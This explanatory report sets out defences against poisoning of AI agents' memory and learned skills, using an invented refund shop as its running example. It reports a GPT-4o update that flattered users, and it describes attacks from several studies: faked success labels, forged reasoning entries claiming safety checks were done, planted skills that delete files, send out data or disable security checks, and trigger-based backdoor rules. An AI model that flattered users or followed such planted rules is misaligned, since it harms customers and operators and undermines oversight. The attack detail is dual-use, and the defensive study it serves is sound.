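The defence marked where each request began and ended, so that the optimizer could distinguish a customer's text from the real score. This cut the increase from 23 points to 7, and the average helpfulness score recovered from 0.57 to 0.61, the same as without an attack. The shop should likewise keep success labels in a separate field that customers can't write to, and clearly mark customers' text wherever a model reads it alongside the labels.

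Zhao and colleagues ran each set-up once, so some of the differences could be due to chance, and taking the highest of 50 values tends to pick out chance peaks. They also compare the run on mostly harmless requests with the run on harmful requests only, in which the optimizer had plenty of reason to write refusals into the instruction. Some of the 10-point rise may therefore come from the milder mix of requests and not from the fake scores.

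### OpenAI's withdrawn update

Giving too much weight to user approval has also caused problems in a widely used product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

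OpenAI explained, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The changes weakened the company's primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

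OpenAI was using the ratings to train the model, whereas the shop uses them mainly to select examples, but the label has the same weakness in both cases. Sincere approval was enough to cause the problem without an attacker. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, so a small group of dishonest raters would have had difficulty shifting the overall signal.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before its release, but that OpenAI launched it because of positive results from A/B tests, which compare users' reactions to two versions. If a company both trains and tests a model on users' approval, the test is likely to miss the fault that the training introduced. Likewise, a shop that judged its refund agent by average star rating would see the rating improve as the agent became more lenient.

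### Comparing the possible labels

The shop could replace the star rating or combine it with other evidence. The main options differ in cost, in what they miss and in how much a customer can influence them.

| Label | Cost | What it misses | What a customer can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's rating | Almost nothing | Whether the refund was allowed, and the views of customers who don't rate | The whole label |
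| Model judge | An extra model call per case, plus regular checks by staff | False claims, if it sees only the conversation, and errors it shares with the agent | The text it reads |
| Policy check against order data | Work to write the rules, connect the data and keep both up to date | Tone, clarity and cases that need discretion | Claims about damage, photographs and the contents of a returned parcel |
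| Delayed outcomes | Weeks of waiting, and the work of matching outcomes to cases | Wrongful refunds that nobody disputes | Whether to return the goods or dispute the payment |

A customer's rating is useful evidence of whether the agent was polite and clear. OpenAI still considers user ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A low rating is a less reliable sign of a mistake when the customer wanted a refund, because it often follows a correct refusal. The shop can keep collecting ratings, but it shouldn't use them to choose which refund decisions the agent learns from.

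A model judge can do better than star ratings if the shop has it assess whether the agent followed the policy. If it assesses whether the customer left happy, it will reproduce the bias in those ratings. Even a judge that checks for policy compliance may accept a customer's false delivery date unless it can see the order. The judge in Xie and colleagues' benchmark agreed with human labels in about 96% of a small validation set, but it had a reference answer for every request. A shop has no such answer for a new case, and the closest substitute is the order data and written policy.

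For most out-of-policy requests, a policy check is the best basis for the label. Ordinary software can compare the order date with the return period and confirm whether a parcel came back, and the customer can't change those records by arguing. The software can also label every case, including the many refusals that the star rating leaves out. Suppose the check stores 95% of correct refusals and 10% of wrongful grants. The ratio of the wrongful-grant storage rate to the correct-refusal storage rate then falls from nine to about 0.1. Under the earlier assumptions of full imitation and a fresh store, the share of wrongful grants drops from 5% to about 0.6% after one round. If ten planted successes passed the check in the first round, the share would rise to about 10% and then fall to about 1% in the next. With the star rating, the share would rise to 60% and then 93%.

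A strict check can cause the opposite error. If it stores wrongful refusals as successes, the agent may learn to turn away customers who are entitled to a refund. So the shop also has to test the label on the 900 requests a week that fall within its policy. The order data can't settle some cases, such as a coat that arrived damaged, and a member of staff may have to decide those. Even a correctly labelled decision may not be a good general rule, as the refund for the recalled kettle showed.

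Delayed outcomes can correct labels that looked right at first. If the agent grants a refund on condition that the customer returns the goods, the shop can wait for the parcel before counting the case as a success. Payment disputes, in which a customer asks the bank to reverse a charge, are less helpful, because a customer who was correctly refused may well file one, while a customer who wrongly received a refund has no reason to. If the shop counted every undisputed case as a success, and customers disputed 10% of correct refusals and no grants, the ratio would be about 1.1. Under the same assumptions, wrongful grants would rise from 5% to 13% in ten rounds, a much slower rise than with the stars.

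The shop would do well to let the policy check decide which cases enter the store, and to hold back refunds that depend on a return until the goods arrive. A model judge with access to the order data could sort the remaining cases for staff. The star ratings would still be useful for comparison. Zhao and colleagues suggest using several independent measures and flagging cases where they differ widely, although they didn't test this. At the shop, the most informative disagreement is a five-star refund that fails the policy check. At the agent's original error rate, there would be only four or five of these a week, so one person could read them all.

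## Checking stored examples before the agent reuses them

A better success label keeps many, but not all, planted successes out of the store. The refund for the recalled kettle would pass a policy check, and someone who can write to the store directly can bypass the check. Whether such a record does harm depends on how often the system retrieves it and how closely the model follows it.

### How a few records come to dominate

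Because the agent retrieves records by similarity, a few planted records can outrank many more ordinary ones. Srivastava and He (2025) demonstrated this in *MemoryGraft* with a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o. Their store held 110 records, 10 of which presented unsafe shortcuts as proven successes. For each of 12 test requests, the system took the three best matches by wording and the three best by meaning, then merged the two lists. Of the 48 records it retrieved, 23 (47.9%) were planted, although planted records made up only 9% of the store. Merging the lists helped the attack because a record had to rank highly on only one of the two measures.

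This experiment measured only retrieval. Srivastava and He argue that the agent would then copy the shortcuts, but they report no figures for its behaviour. They wrote the test requests by hand and acknowledge that a larger and more varied set would be needed. The attack also relied on the agent running code it found in documents. That code built the whole test store, including the 100 ordinary records, so the planted records were never tested against a history from real use. A refund agent has no reason to run code from a customer's document, but the ranking problem would be the same however the records got into the store.

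### Whether the model follows what it retrieves

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that were not under attack. One answered questions about medical records, one planned a car's path and one classified attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern the researchers call experience-following. This correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar answers.

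Xiong and colleagues ran another, more convincing test on the driving agent. They kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored outputs with correct ones, and performance improved immediately. The agent had evidently been copying errors from its examples. It then stored the flawed results, which became examples for later tasks. When the agent stored everything, or let a language model choose what to store, the gap between the original and corrected versions widened over time.

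Accuracy depended heavily on which results the system stored. The medical agent answered 17% of questions correctly with a fixed set of 100 records and 13% when it also stored every new result. Accuracy rose to 31% when a language model selected the results to store, and to 39% when the system stored only results that matched the known answer. A shop could not apply that last filter to new cases because it would not have the answers.

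In *ExpGuard*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) adapted the MemoryGraft attack to three sets of agent tasks and counted how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, which MemoryGraft had not measured. Without a defence, the agent did so in 49.7% to 67.9% of runs, depending on the task set, and completed its legitimate task in only 21.8% to 37.2%.

### The chances at the refund shop

Suppose the invented shop has 2,000 stored records, of which 20 are planted cases of refunds for coats returned after the deadline. Planted records are then 1% of the store. But only 40 genuine records concern the same type of case, so a third of the 60 relevant records are planted. If the system draws five of those 60 at random, the chance that none is planted is

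C(40, 5) / C(60, 5) = 658,008 / 5,461,512 ≈ 12%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k records from n. The agent therefore sees at least one planted record for 88% of such requests. For 20% of them, planted records make up at least three of the five examples.

The real chances may be higher, because retrieval isn't random. An attacker who knows roughly how customers phrase their requests can make planted records rank above genuine ones.

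### Provenance and signatures

The first check is whether a record came from its stated source. The system can store each record's provenance, including the account and channel it came from, and have trusted code sign the record when writing it. At retrieval, the system discards any record without a valid signature. Srivastava and He propose this defence but didn't test it. It should stop the agent from reusing made-up cases that someone writes straight into the database. The agent would lose few useful records, apart from old ones that the system never signed.

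A signature proves that the agent wrote a record, but not that the lesson in it is sound. In all four write channels that Dash and colleagues describe, the agent or its own software saves the entry, so the signature would cover planted content too. If a customer at the shop talks the agent into a wrongful refund, the record of that refund is genuine and has a valid signature.

In the preprint *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested signatures against an attacker who controls a component allowed to write to memory. The attacker's entries falsely stated that the agent had already carried out a required safety check. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 99% to 100% of trials despite the signatures, about as often as with no defence.

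Their own defence compares such claims with a separate log of completed actions, which only trusted code can write. The agent may skip a safety check only if the log shows that the check took place. Across three models and three simulated tasks, no attack succeeded and the defence blocked no legitimate shortcut. However, it protects only the decisions that the operator has connected to the log. The shop could use its warehouse log to verify a record that a parcel came back. The log wouldn't reveal that a refund the agent actually paid was wrongful.

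### Limits on each source

The shop can also use provenance to limit how many records one customer can supply. If the 20 planted records come from four accounts belonging to the same person, and the shop allows one record per account for each type of case, four planted records remain. The table shows how this and other changes affect a random draw of five records, assuming that every genuine record comes from a different customer.

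| Situation | Planted | Genuine | At least one planted | Most are planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20 | 40 | 88% | 20% |
| One record per account, four accounts | 4 | 40 | 39% | 0.3% |
| The same, with the accounts recognised as one person's | 1 | 40 | 12% | 0% |
| One record per account, 20 accounts | 20 | 40 | 88% | 20% |
| No limit, but more genuine records | 20 | 400 | 22% | 0.1% |

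The limit works only as well as the shop can recognise accounts that belong together. If one person runs 20 accounts and the shop takes them for 20 customers, each account can supply its permitted record and the limit has no effect. Shared payment cards, addresses or devices reveal some links, but families and colleagues share these too, so a shop that links accounts too readily will discard some genuine cases. The limit also excludes some records from regular customers, though the shop can still use those for other purposes.

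The last row shows that storing correct refusals helps. With 400 genuine records of the same type, planted ones seldom form a majority, even without a limit. This is consistent with Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' finding that closely similar correct records offer protection.

### Comparison with written policy

Before reusing a record, the system can rerun the policy check that assigns the success label. This catches records that were stored without going through the check, and those that were correct when the agent made them but no longer are. If the shop shortens its return period, many old refunds become misleading examples.

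Srivastava and He suggest building such a check into the ranking. In simplified notation, their score for a stored record i and a new request q is

S = α · sim(q, i) − β · risk(i)

where sim is similarity, risk is the estimated likelihood that the record breaks the agent's rules, and α and β set the weight of each. Records above a certain risk drop out altogether, however similar they are. They didn't test this proposal either. For refunds, the shop can often replace the estimate with a direct check of dates and returned parcels.

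The agent can still learn the wrong lesson from a record that complies with the policy, and the comparison won't catch this. The kettle refund was correct, so it will pass the comparison every time. The shop can reduce the danger by storing the reason for the refund, here the recalled batch number, with the record. The check can also exclude refunds that staff granted as a goodwill gesture, because exceptions that needed human judgement are seldom good examples for the agent to copy.

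### Contradiction checks

A-MemGuard, a defence that several of these papers test, instead compares the retrieved records with one another. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), A-MemGuard has the model reason separately from each record and measures how far each line of reasoning departs from the rest. It then removes the records behind the outliers and saves the rejected reasoning as a lesson for later cases.

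Chen, Pan and colleagues found this defense effective against their version of MemoryGraft. The attack success rate fell to between 10.9% and 20.4%, and the agent completed its legitimate task in 61.8% to 65.0% of runs.

But this method depends on planted records being in the minority. With no limit on sources at the invented shop, about 68% of draws contain one or two planted records, which a contradiction check might remove. In the 20% of draws where planted records are the majority, the check would tend to remove the genuine ones. The same can happen without an attacker if most stored examples are wrongful refunds that earned five-star ratings, because a correct refusal is then the outlier. Limits on sources and better success labels make the check much more reliable.

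*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes FARMA, an attack that exploits this weakness. FARMA forges entries in the agent's record of its own reasoning to make it look as if a safety check has already taken place. It then adds supporting entries until the forgeries form the consensus. On a medical-records agent, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials with or without A-MemGuard. A-MemGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 52% to 46% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% on a shopping agent.

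To use FARMA, an attacker must be able to write to the agent's memory and label entries as the agent's own, which an ordinary customer can't do. A customer with many accounts could still build a false majority out of real cases. Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the lower success rates on the last two agents to competing evidence, such as product listings, that those agents saw when they decided. That is a good reason to show the refund agent the order data and the written policy alongside its examples.

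A contradiction check can't work when there is only one record. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for the poisoning of memory as it forms, notes that consensus is undefined in that case, and its adaptation of A-MemGuard then skips validation. Reasoning separately about every record also takes time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that this reduces throughput by about 15% and that A-MemGuard stops over 95% of attacks. Both figures are second-hand, and the FARMA results show that the 95% figure can't hold for every attack. The check can also discard rare but correct exceptions, because they look like outliers.

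### Risk scores

A risk score rates each record separately, so it can work even when most records are planted. It relies on detectable differences between planted and genuine records, and the evidence for such differences is mixed.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested a trust score from 0 to 1 on their medical-records agent. The score combined checks on the answer, on the safety of the generated code and for known poisoning patterns, and a language model made part of the judgement. They sent 101 attack queries in each of two runs. When GPT-4o-mini served as both agent and judge, the scoring step rejected all 23 candidate records that reached it, including harmless ones, so the store was free of poisoned records only because it was empty.

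With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were planted. Every accepted record had a perfect score of 1.0, so raising the threshold couldn't have separated the planted records from the other 28. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that the score filtered for the model's confidence, not safety. A shop using a model's score should test it on a mixture of good and planted records, because a low leak rate may only mean that the system stores nothing.

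SENTINEL, the defence that Karamchandani and colleagues designed against FARMA, relies on fixed rules. It applies simple filters first, then a component that looks for five signs of forgery, such as an entry claiming more precedents than the store contains. SENTINEL cut FARMA's success rate to zero on the medical and shopping agents and to 6% on the question-answering agent. It rejected none of 326 genuine entries. On the medical agent, removing the forgery component returned the attack's success rate to 100%, while removing any one of the other filters made no difference.

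These results hold for an attacker who doesn't adapt. In a preliminary test by Karamchandani and colleagues, SENTINEL gave no significant protection against reworded entries. Rahman and Kim reproduced the defence and confirmed this on three models, with 300 trials on each. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the reworded attack succeeded 133 times with SENTINEL and 133 times without it.

Their version of SENTINEL also blocked 33% of legitimate shortcuts in the main simulations and 50% in a test on another agent framework. The original test had no false alarms, but it used different genuine entries. Rahman and Kim deliberately included some written in the style of an audit log, which resemble forgeries. A shop whose case notes follow a standard template could have the same problem.

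A third system, AM-Sentry, scores each memory on its source as well as its content. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra tested it against their own attack, GhostWriter, which sends misleading emails and calendar invitations to an office assistant. The test covered 16 scenarios, five memory systems and four models. Without a defence, the assistants stored the attacker's content about 98% of the time, and it altered their later behaviour about 60% of the time on average.

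AM-Sentry has three levels of strictness for deciding what to save. At the middle level, a model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for how identifiable its origin is (o), how reliable it is (r), how useful it will be (u) and how close it comes to an instruction (t). Ordinary code then calculates a usefulness score U and a vulnerability score V:

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

The system saves the candidate only if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. An instruction from an unknown source has t = 1 and o = 0, so V is 1 and the system rejects it. A plain fact has t = 0, so V is 0 whatever its source.

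This formula is a poor fit for planted successes, because a past refund case reads as a fact even though the agent may follow it like an instruction. The shop would have to score past decisions as instructions before using it. Torres, Shrestha and Misra chose the weights by intuition and say they may not be the best ones.

At the strictest level, one model checks the candidate against a seven-item list, which includes contradictions and whether anyone can verify the claim. A second model then looks for signs that the candidate manipulated the first. Torres, Shrestha and Misra focused on attacks phrased as polite requests or false facts, which were the hardest to detect. With three of the four models, the strictest level let through an average of 15% of these attacks. With the small Llama 3.1 8B, it let through 77%, apparently because that model struggled with the format. PromptArmor, a prompt-injection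 filter, caught 85% of attacks phrased as orders but only 6% of the polite ones.

### Expiry

Expiry removes records after a set time, or once they stop being useful. This limits how long a planted record can influence the agent after an attack ends, and it also removes cases decided under an old policy. Expiry does much less against an attacker who keeps planting records, because genuine records expire too. If it halves the shop's 60 relevant records to 10 planted and 20 genuine, the chance of drawing at least one planted record is 89% and the chance that most of the records drawn are planted is 19%, both almost the same as before.

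Deleting records doesn't necessarily make an agent worse. Xiong and colleagues removed records that their medical agent seldom retrieved, which shrank the store from 1,012 records to 302 and left accuracy at 39%. When they instead removed records that had repeatedly led to poor results, accuracy rose to 43%. In these runs, they judged results against known answers. When they used a language model as the judge, removing records that had led to poor results lowered the network agent's accuracy from 61% to 53%, because the model's judgments sometimes caused good examples to be deleted.

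Neither rule is sure to catch a planted success. The system may retrieve it often, and if the shop still judges results by star ratings, the refunds it leads to will look excellent. Deleting seldom-used records also leaves fewer examples of rare types of case, where a few planted records can dominate most easily. The shop could exempt a small set of staff-approved examples of each type from deletion.

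*MemGuard* (2026), a separate system from A-MemGuard, takes a more gradual approach. It stores each record with the results of earlier checks and links to conflicting records, and uses these to give doubtful records less weight or retire them. It outperformed the strongest competing memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on one set of web tasks. These tests measured ordinary performance and don't show how well it resists an attack.

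### Screening at retrieval

Unlike all the earlier checks, a check just before a record enters the model's context can take the new request into account. The kettle record is true, properly signed and within policy. The system can detect that the recall doesn't apply only when another customer asks about a different kettle.

AM-Sentry's retrieval screen uses a model to drop records that are irrelevant to the request, contain instructions, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. Combined with the strictest saving policy, it reduced GhostWriter's average success rate to below 12% on three models and to 20% on Llama. The loss of useful memory was modest. For most models on one memory system, the score for matching reference answers fell by about 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the test used an invented work week and attackers who didn't know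 about the defence.

ExpGuard screens stored records with a model trained on replays. Chen, Pan and colleagues restored a task to the moment before the agent used a record, then ran it once with the original record and once with a version whose advice they had neutralised. They labelled the record an attack risk if the attack succeeded only with the original, and a task risk if the agent completed its legitimate work only with the neutralised version. They then trained the model to predict both risks from the record's text, its provenance and the current task. When either predicted risk is high, a language model rewrites the record and the system scores it again, withholding it if it still looks dangerous.

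ExpGuard reduced the success rate of the adapted MemoryGraft attack to between 8.8% and 16.8%, slightly below the rate with A-MemGuard on each task set. PIGuard, a prompt-injection filter, reduced it only to between 37.1% and 56.7%. This is further evidence that filters built to find hidden instructions do poorly against false case histories.

The main drawback of screening is false alarms. At a setting that flagged 10% of harmless records, ExpGuard identified 69.2% to 75.8% of the risky ones. If the same rates applied to the shop's 2,000 records, the screen would flag about 14 or 15 of the 20 planted records, along with 198 genuine ones. Rewriting flagged records preserves some of their value, but a rewritten refund case no longer describes what happened. The shop would do better to keep the original and withhold it from the agent until staff have reviewed it.

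The shop could also run a simpler replay, testing the same case with and without a particular record. If the agent refuses a late return when it sees only the policy and order data, but grants it after also seeing the record, staff should review that record before the agent uses it again. This doubles the model calls for the cases tested, so the shop might reserve it for expensive refunds and for records that the system retrieves unusually often.

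A strict screen will sometimes leave the agent with no examples. This is tolerable for refunds, because the models that Shao and colleagues tested went wrong only when they had a history, and the shop's agent would still have the written policy and the order to work from.

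## Reviewing lessons before they become standing rules

Promoting a lesson to a standing rule creates a danger that retrieving records doesn't, because the agent applies the rule to every case its wording covers, including cases quite unlike the records behind it. Suppose 10 of the invented shop's 100 weekly out-of-policy requests concern coats returned late, and an attacker plants a few such refunds. If the agent retrieves them only for late coats, they put at most $800 a week at risk. If the system turns them into a general rule about making exceptions for unhappy customers, the rule covers all 100 requests, worth $8,000 a week.

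Distilling past cases into lessons can also make an agent more vulnerable to planted ones. Wang and colleagues compared an agent that saw planted cases directly with one that first summarised them into lessons. When the agent saw the cases directly, the attack succeeded in 47% of mathematics tasks, 34% of medical questions and 65% of tool-use tasks. When it summarised them first, the rates were 59%, 52% and 72%. A likely reason is that a full case includes details that suggest where it may not apply, and a summary leaves many of them out.

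One advantage of promotion is that a person can check a proposed rule before it takes effect. Nobody can read every conversation, but a rule is a short text, and the shop knows when it will take effect.

### How a planted pattern becomes a rule

PoisonedEvolution, Chen and colleagues' attack on skill-distilling systems, needs three steps to succeed, and a defence can stop it by blocking any one of them. The planted records must reach the model that writes the skill (inclusion), the model must identify the planted behaviour as a reusable cause of success (attribution), and the behaviour must appear in the finished skill (realization).

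They tested the attack on batches of 30 records, the same size as the invented shop's, each with 3 planted records. On SkillClaw, the planted behaviour entered the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91%). These trials covered six models and four kinds of behaviour: sending out confidential data, deleting source files, installing software from the attacker's server and switching off security checks. On Trace2Skill, the attack succeeded in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%). The planted records there described failed tasks and made it look as though the tasks had failed because the behaviour was missing.

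The number of planted records that agreed with one another mattered more than their share of the batch. In batches of 30, the attack succeeded in 5 of 25 trials with one planted record, 21 with two and all 25 with three. When the batch grew to 100, three planted records still succeeded in 22 of 25 trials. Larger batches are therefore a weak defence, because three consistent cases can look like a pattern even when they make up only 3% of the evidence.

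Presenting the behaviour as the reason the task had succeeded made a similar difference. The behaviour then reached the skill in all 25 trials, compared with 8 of 25 when the records merely contained it at one point.

Results also varied with the model and the system. GPT-5.4 wrote the planted behaviour into 70 of 100 skills, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and one of the Qwen models did so every time. Advice to switch off security checks got into 146 of 150 skills on SkillClaw but only 28 of 150 on Trace2Skill, probably because such advice seldom looks like the fix for a failed spreadsheet task. A filter tuned to the bad rules one system tends to write may be much less useful on another system.

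Chen and colleagues measured these rates with SkillClaw's two optional quality checks switched off. The checks might have stopped some of the attacks, though a poisoned skill can still be useful and so might pass them. In a small test on 100 ordinary spreadsheet tasks, an agent with a poisoned skill solved 20, and an agent without any skill solved 18.

The experiments measured only the text of the skills, so 91% is not the chance of actual damage. But they also covered only one round of learning, and in a deployed system a new rule can gain further support from the records it helps create.

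### Checking who supports a rule

Chen and colleagues also tried a defence that checks where a pattern's support comes from. A pattern needs support from at least three users, from three separate clusters of related contributors. No single source may supply most of the support, and closely similar wording counts against the pattern. Three planted records had poisoned the skill in all 25 trials without this gate, but none got through once it was in place.

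That result is weaker evidence than it seems. All the planted records came from a single cluster, and Chen and colleagues assumed that the system could already group them, so a gate that requires three clusters was bound to block them. They tested only one legitimate pattern, which was supported by five varied sessions, and the gate accepted it. They acknowledge that coordinated accounts may imitate diversity. Limiting how many records each source can supply has the same weakness.

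At the shop, the gate would stop a customer who used one account. It would not stop a rule learned from the star ratings, because the four or five wrongful refunds that earn five stars each week come from different and mostly honest customers. It would also block a correct rule supported by only two owners of recalled kettles. The shop should therefore hold a rule with narrow support for review, but it should not approve a rule automatically just because its support is broad.

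Chen and colleagues recommend keeping a history of each rule that lists the records for and against it, who contributed them, which version of the model distilled the rule, and exactly how the text changed. Checking only where the skill file came from wouldn't help, because the shop's own system would have written the poisoned rule.

### Rules with a trigger

Planted rules, like planted memories, can depend on a trigger. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) tested whether an attacker could create such a rule just by sending requests, without access to the skills, the stored records or the distilling model. They attacked SkillOpt and Trace2Skill on tasks involving search questions, office documents and spreadsheets. Each batch of 40 records included 20 from the attacker's requests, which contained the trigger, and 20 from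 ordinary requests. In place of a harmful action, they planted a harmless one, such as adding an extra line to the answer.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the task correctly and took the extra action. On average across the three kinds of task, this happened in 46% to 71% of triggered cases on SkillOpt and 47% to 71% on Trace2Skill, depending on the model. These rates understate how reliably the agents followed the rule, because the agents failed many tasks for unrelated reasons. With GPT-5.5 on SkillOpt, the agent solved 71.7% of the triggered tasks and took the extra action in nearly all of them.

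Fewer planted records also worked. On SkillOpt, planting 5 records among 40 gave a success rate of 39.4%, compared with 51.7% for 20. The main experiment gave 45.6% with 20, so differences of a few points may be chance. Later updates from ordinary records didn't remove the rule. The success rate was still between 42% and 47% after up to five updates, so the shop can't assume a bad rule will disappear on its own.

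SkillOpt chooses between revisions by how well they perform on held-out tasks. Luo and colleagues kept its default settings, except that they ran only one stage of learning, and the rule still passed. This supports the suspicion that quality checks alone wouldn't stop PoisonedEvolution either, because an extra action can leave performance on the original task unharmed. Models trained as safety filters didn't solve the problem. When Luo and colleagues ran the whole process on the safeguard version of a small open model, the attack's success rate fell from 53.9% to 43.3%, but with the safeguard version of a larger model it rose from 47.8% to 51.7%.

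A refund agent might learn a rule to waive the return requirement whenever an order note contains some odd phrase. Ordinary customers would never use it, so tests on ordinary cases would show nothing wrong. Someone reading the rule would be much more likely to catch the problem, because the shop has no business reason for such a condition.

Reviewers may also be able to detect the attack in the source records. When the records showed only the extra action, without stating the rule behind it, the attack succeeded in 6% of cases on SkillOpt and 18% on Trace2Skill. The more successful versions included an explicit statement of the rule, which a reviewer could find.

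### True successes that make bad rules

Reading the source records helps less when they are all correct. Wang and colleagues named their attack Obsessive Experience Poisoning because the agent becomes fixed on a lesson that holds only in special cases. In one of their examples, the planted cases described trips ruined by storms that nobody had checked for, and the agent concluded that it must look up the weather before booking any travel. It later did so for a customer who had to attend an indoor business meeting whatever the forecast. The lookup makes sense for a beach holiday, but the agent now does it for every booking, which wastes time and money when the forecast wouldn't change the plan.

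Most of the attack's success came from the warnings of disaster. When each planted case contained only a question and its correct solution, the attack succeeded in 15% of mathematics tasks, 10% of medical questions and 18% of tool-use tasks. Adding an account of terrible consequences raised these rates to 59%, 52% and 72%. The attack was weak when planted cases made up a small share of what the agent reflected on, and strongest when the agent reflected only on planted cases.

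The attack in *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses true successes. The attacker chooses records of tasks in which some behaviour was right, then adds notes on how it contributed to the success and what might have happened without it. The attacker doesn't change the task, the agent's actions or the verified result. The attack does harm when the system that distils the records into skills includes the behaviour but leaves out the conditions under which it was right.

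In one case involving code for handling tables, the tasks in the source records called for renumbering the rows. The resulting skill was to renumber them after any filtering, grouping or selection. In a later task that depended on the original row numbers, the agent followed the skill and produced a wrong answer, although it had solved the same task without the skill.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and writing code. They used Trace2Skill and AutoSkill, which also distils skills from past interactions. An attack counted as successful if the agent solved a case without the attack, but got it wrong afterwards and showed signs of following the planted rule. The table gives the success rate by number of records supplied.

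| Task | System | 5 records | 10 records | 15 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | Trace2Skill | 34.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Sentence inference | AutoSkill | 15.3% | 24.0% | 73.7% |
| Same meaning | Trace2Skill | 23.5% | 73.5% | 95.7% |
| Same meaning | AutoSkill | 1.3% | 12.4% | 17.9% |
| Code | Trace2Skill | 13.8% | 14.3% | 36.6% |
| Code | AutoSkill | 2.2% | 26.2% | 30.6% |

More records made the attack stronger in every row, but there was no simple threshold. The peak of 95.71% is specific to one model, DeepSeek V4-Flash. On the same task and system, the rate was 24.12% with Qwen V3.8 Flash and 17.24% with GPT-5.5. On AutoSkill, however, DeepSeek had the lowest rate of the three at 17.86%, compared with 64.12% for Qwen and 52.30% for GPT-5.5. An operator can't infer much about one combination of model and learning system from results on another.

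The table is useful for showing how badly a rule can fail outside its proper conditions, but it doesn't show how often ordinary requests would go wrong. For sentence inference, Zhang and colleagues used only test cases in which the planted shortcut was misleading. They probably did much the same for the same-meaning task, where accuracy on Trace2Skill fell from 78.57% to 3.81%, far below what guessing would achieve on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions.

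The attack also relies on the strong assumption that the attacker selects the records from which the system forms the skill and can annotate them, so no ordinary records dilute the lesson. A customer asking for a refund can't do this, but an employee, a contractor or a supplier of ready-made examples might be able to.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the annotations on AutoSkill, accuracy recovered from 24% to 96% on sentence inference and from 58% to 90% on the same-meaning task, but only went from 44% to 45% on code. Together with Wang and colleagues' result for the warnings, this suggests that true records often become dangerous through an added explanation of what they prove. The shop can therefore give the distilling step the order data, the agent's action and the outcome of the policy check, but leave out customers' accounts of why a refund was right.

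### Conflicting results for PoisonedEvolution

Zhang and colleagues also tested PoisonedEvolution, and their findings seem to contradict each other. In a preliminary study, they ran the attack nine times each on Trace2Skill and AutoSkill, and the complete target behaviour never appeared in a skill. Trace2Skill rejected all nine attempts. Yet in their main results, the same attack has a success rate of 93.55% on Trace2Skill for the same-meaning task.

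The paper's appendices show that the two tests differed in what they measured and in what the attacker tried to teach. The preliminary study checked whether the skill contained a complete behaviour, while the main experiment counted later wrong answers. For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues adapted PoisonedEvolution to promote the same harmless-looking behaviour as their own attack. In the same-meaning task, this was a shortcut that treats two sentences as equivalent if they contain the same words. They gave PoisonedEvolution ten records of success and five of failure.

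Zhang and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the most likely cause is the change of behaviour. Across the two attacks in the preliminary study, the learning systems rejected 24 of 36 attempts on safety grounds, but a shortcut for comparing sentences contains nothing unsafe for a safety check to flag.

The nine rejections also sit oddly with Chen and colleagues' own success rate of 61.5% on Trace2Skill. At that rate, the chance of nine failures in a row would be

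(1 − 0.615)⁹ ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 5,000. If all nine attempts had involved the kind of behaviour that did worst in Chen and colleagues' trials, with a success rate of 18.7%, the chance would be about 16%. The models and planted behaviours may well have differed too. Chen and colleagues used stand-ins such as a temporary folder or a toy setting, which a model may accept more readily than a plainly harmful instruction.

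The higher figures are more relevant to a refund agent. A rule to be flexible with late returns looks like ordinary customer service, so the shop shouldn't expect the distilling model to reject it as unsafe.

### A review procedure for the shop

The shop can keep each new or changed rule as a draft, which the agent doesn't use until a reviewer approves it. Suppose the system proposes a rule after several customers receive refunds for recalled kettles. The reviewer might see the following sheet, which is invented, like the shop.

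| Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Change | Adds the rule "Refund faulty kettles without asking for their return" |
| Source records | Four refunds, from four accounts, two of which share a delivery address |
| Records against it | Eleven refunds in which the agent correctly asked for the kettle back |
| Conditions | None in the draft, though all four source records concern the recalled batch |
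| Cases where it should not apply | With the rule, the agent waived the return for 17 of 20 kettles outside the recall; without it, for 1 of 20 |
| Money at stake | Up to the full price of every kettle sold |

Reviewers should see the change beside the old wording, because a small edit can remove an important limit. If the system replaces "refund recalled kettles" with "refund faulty kettles", the new wording looks harmless by itself, but it no longer limits refunds to recalled kettles.

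The source records should show their owners, their dates, any links between accounts, and which version of the rules the agent was using at the time. Chen and colleagues warn that a poisoned skill may generate its own supporting evidence, so the reviewer shouldn't count refunds that the agent granted because of an earlier version of the same rule. Records that contradict the rule matter just as much. Eleven kettles that customers did have to send back strongly suggest that the draft is too broad.

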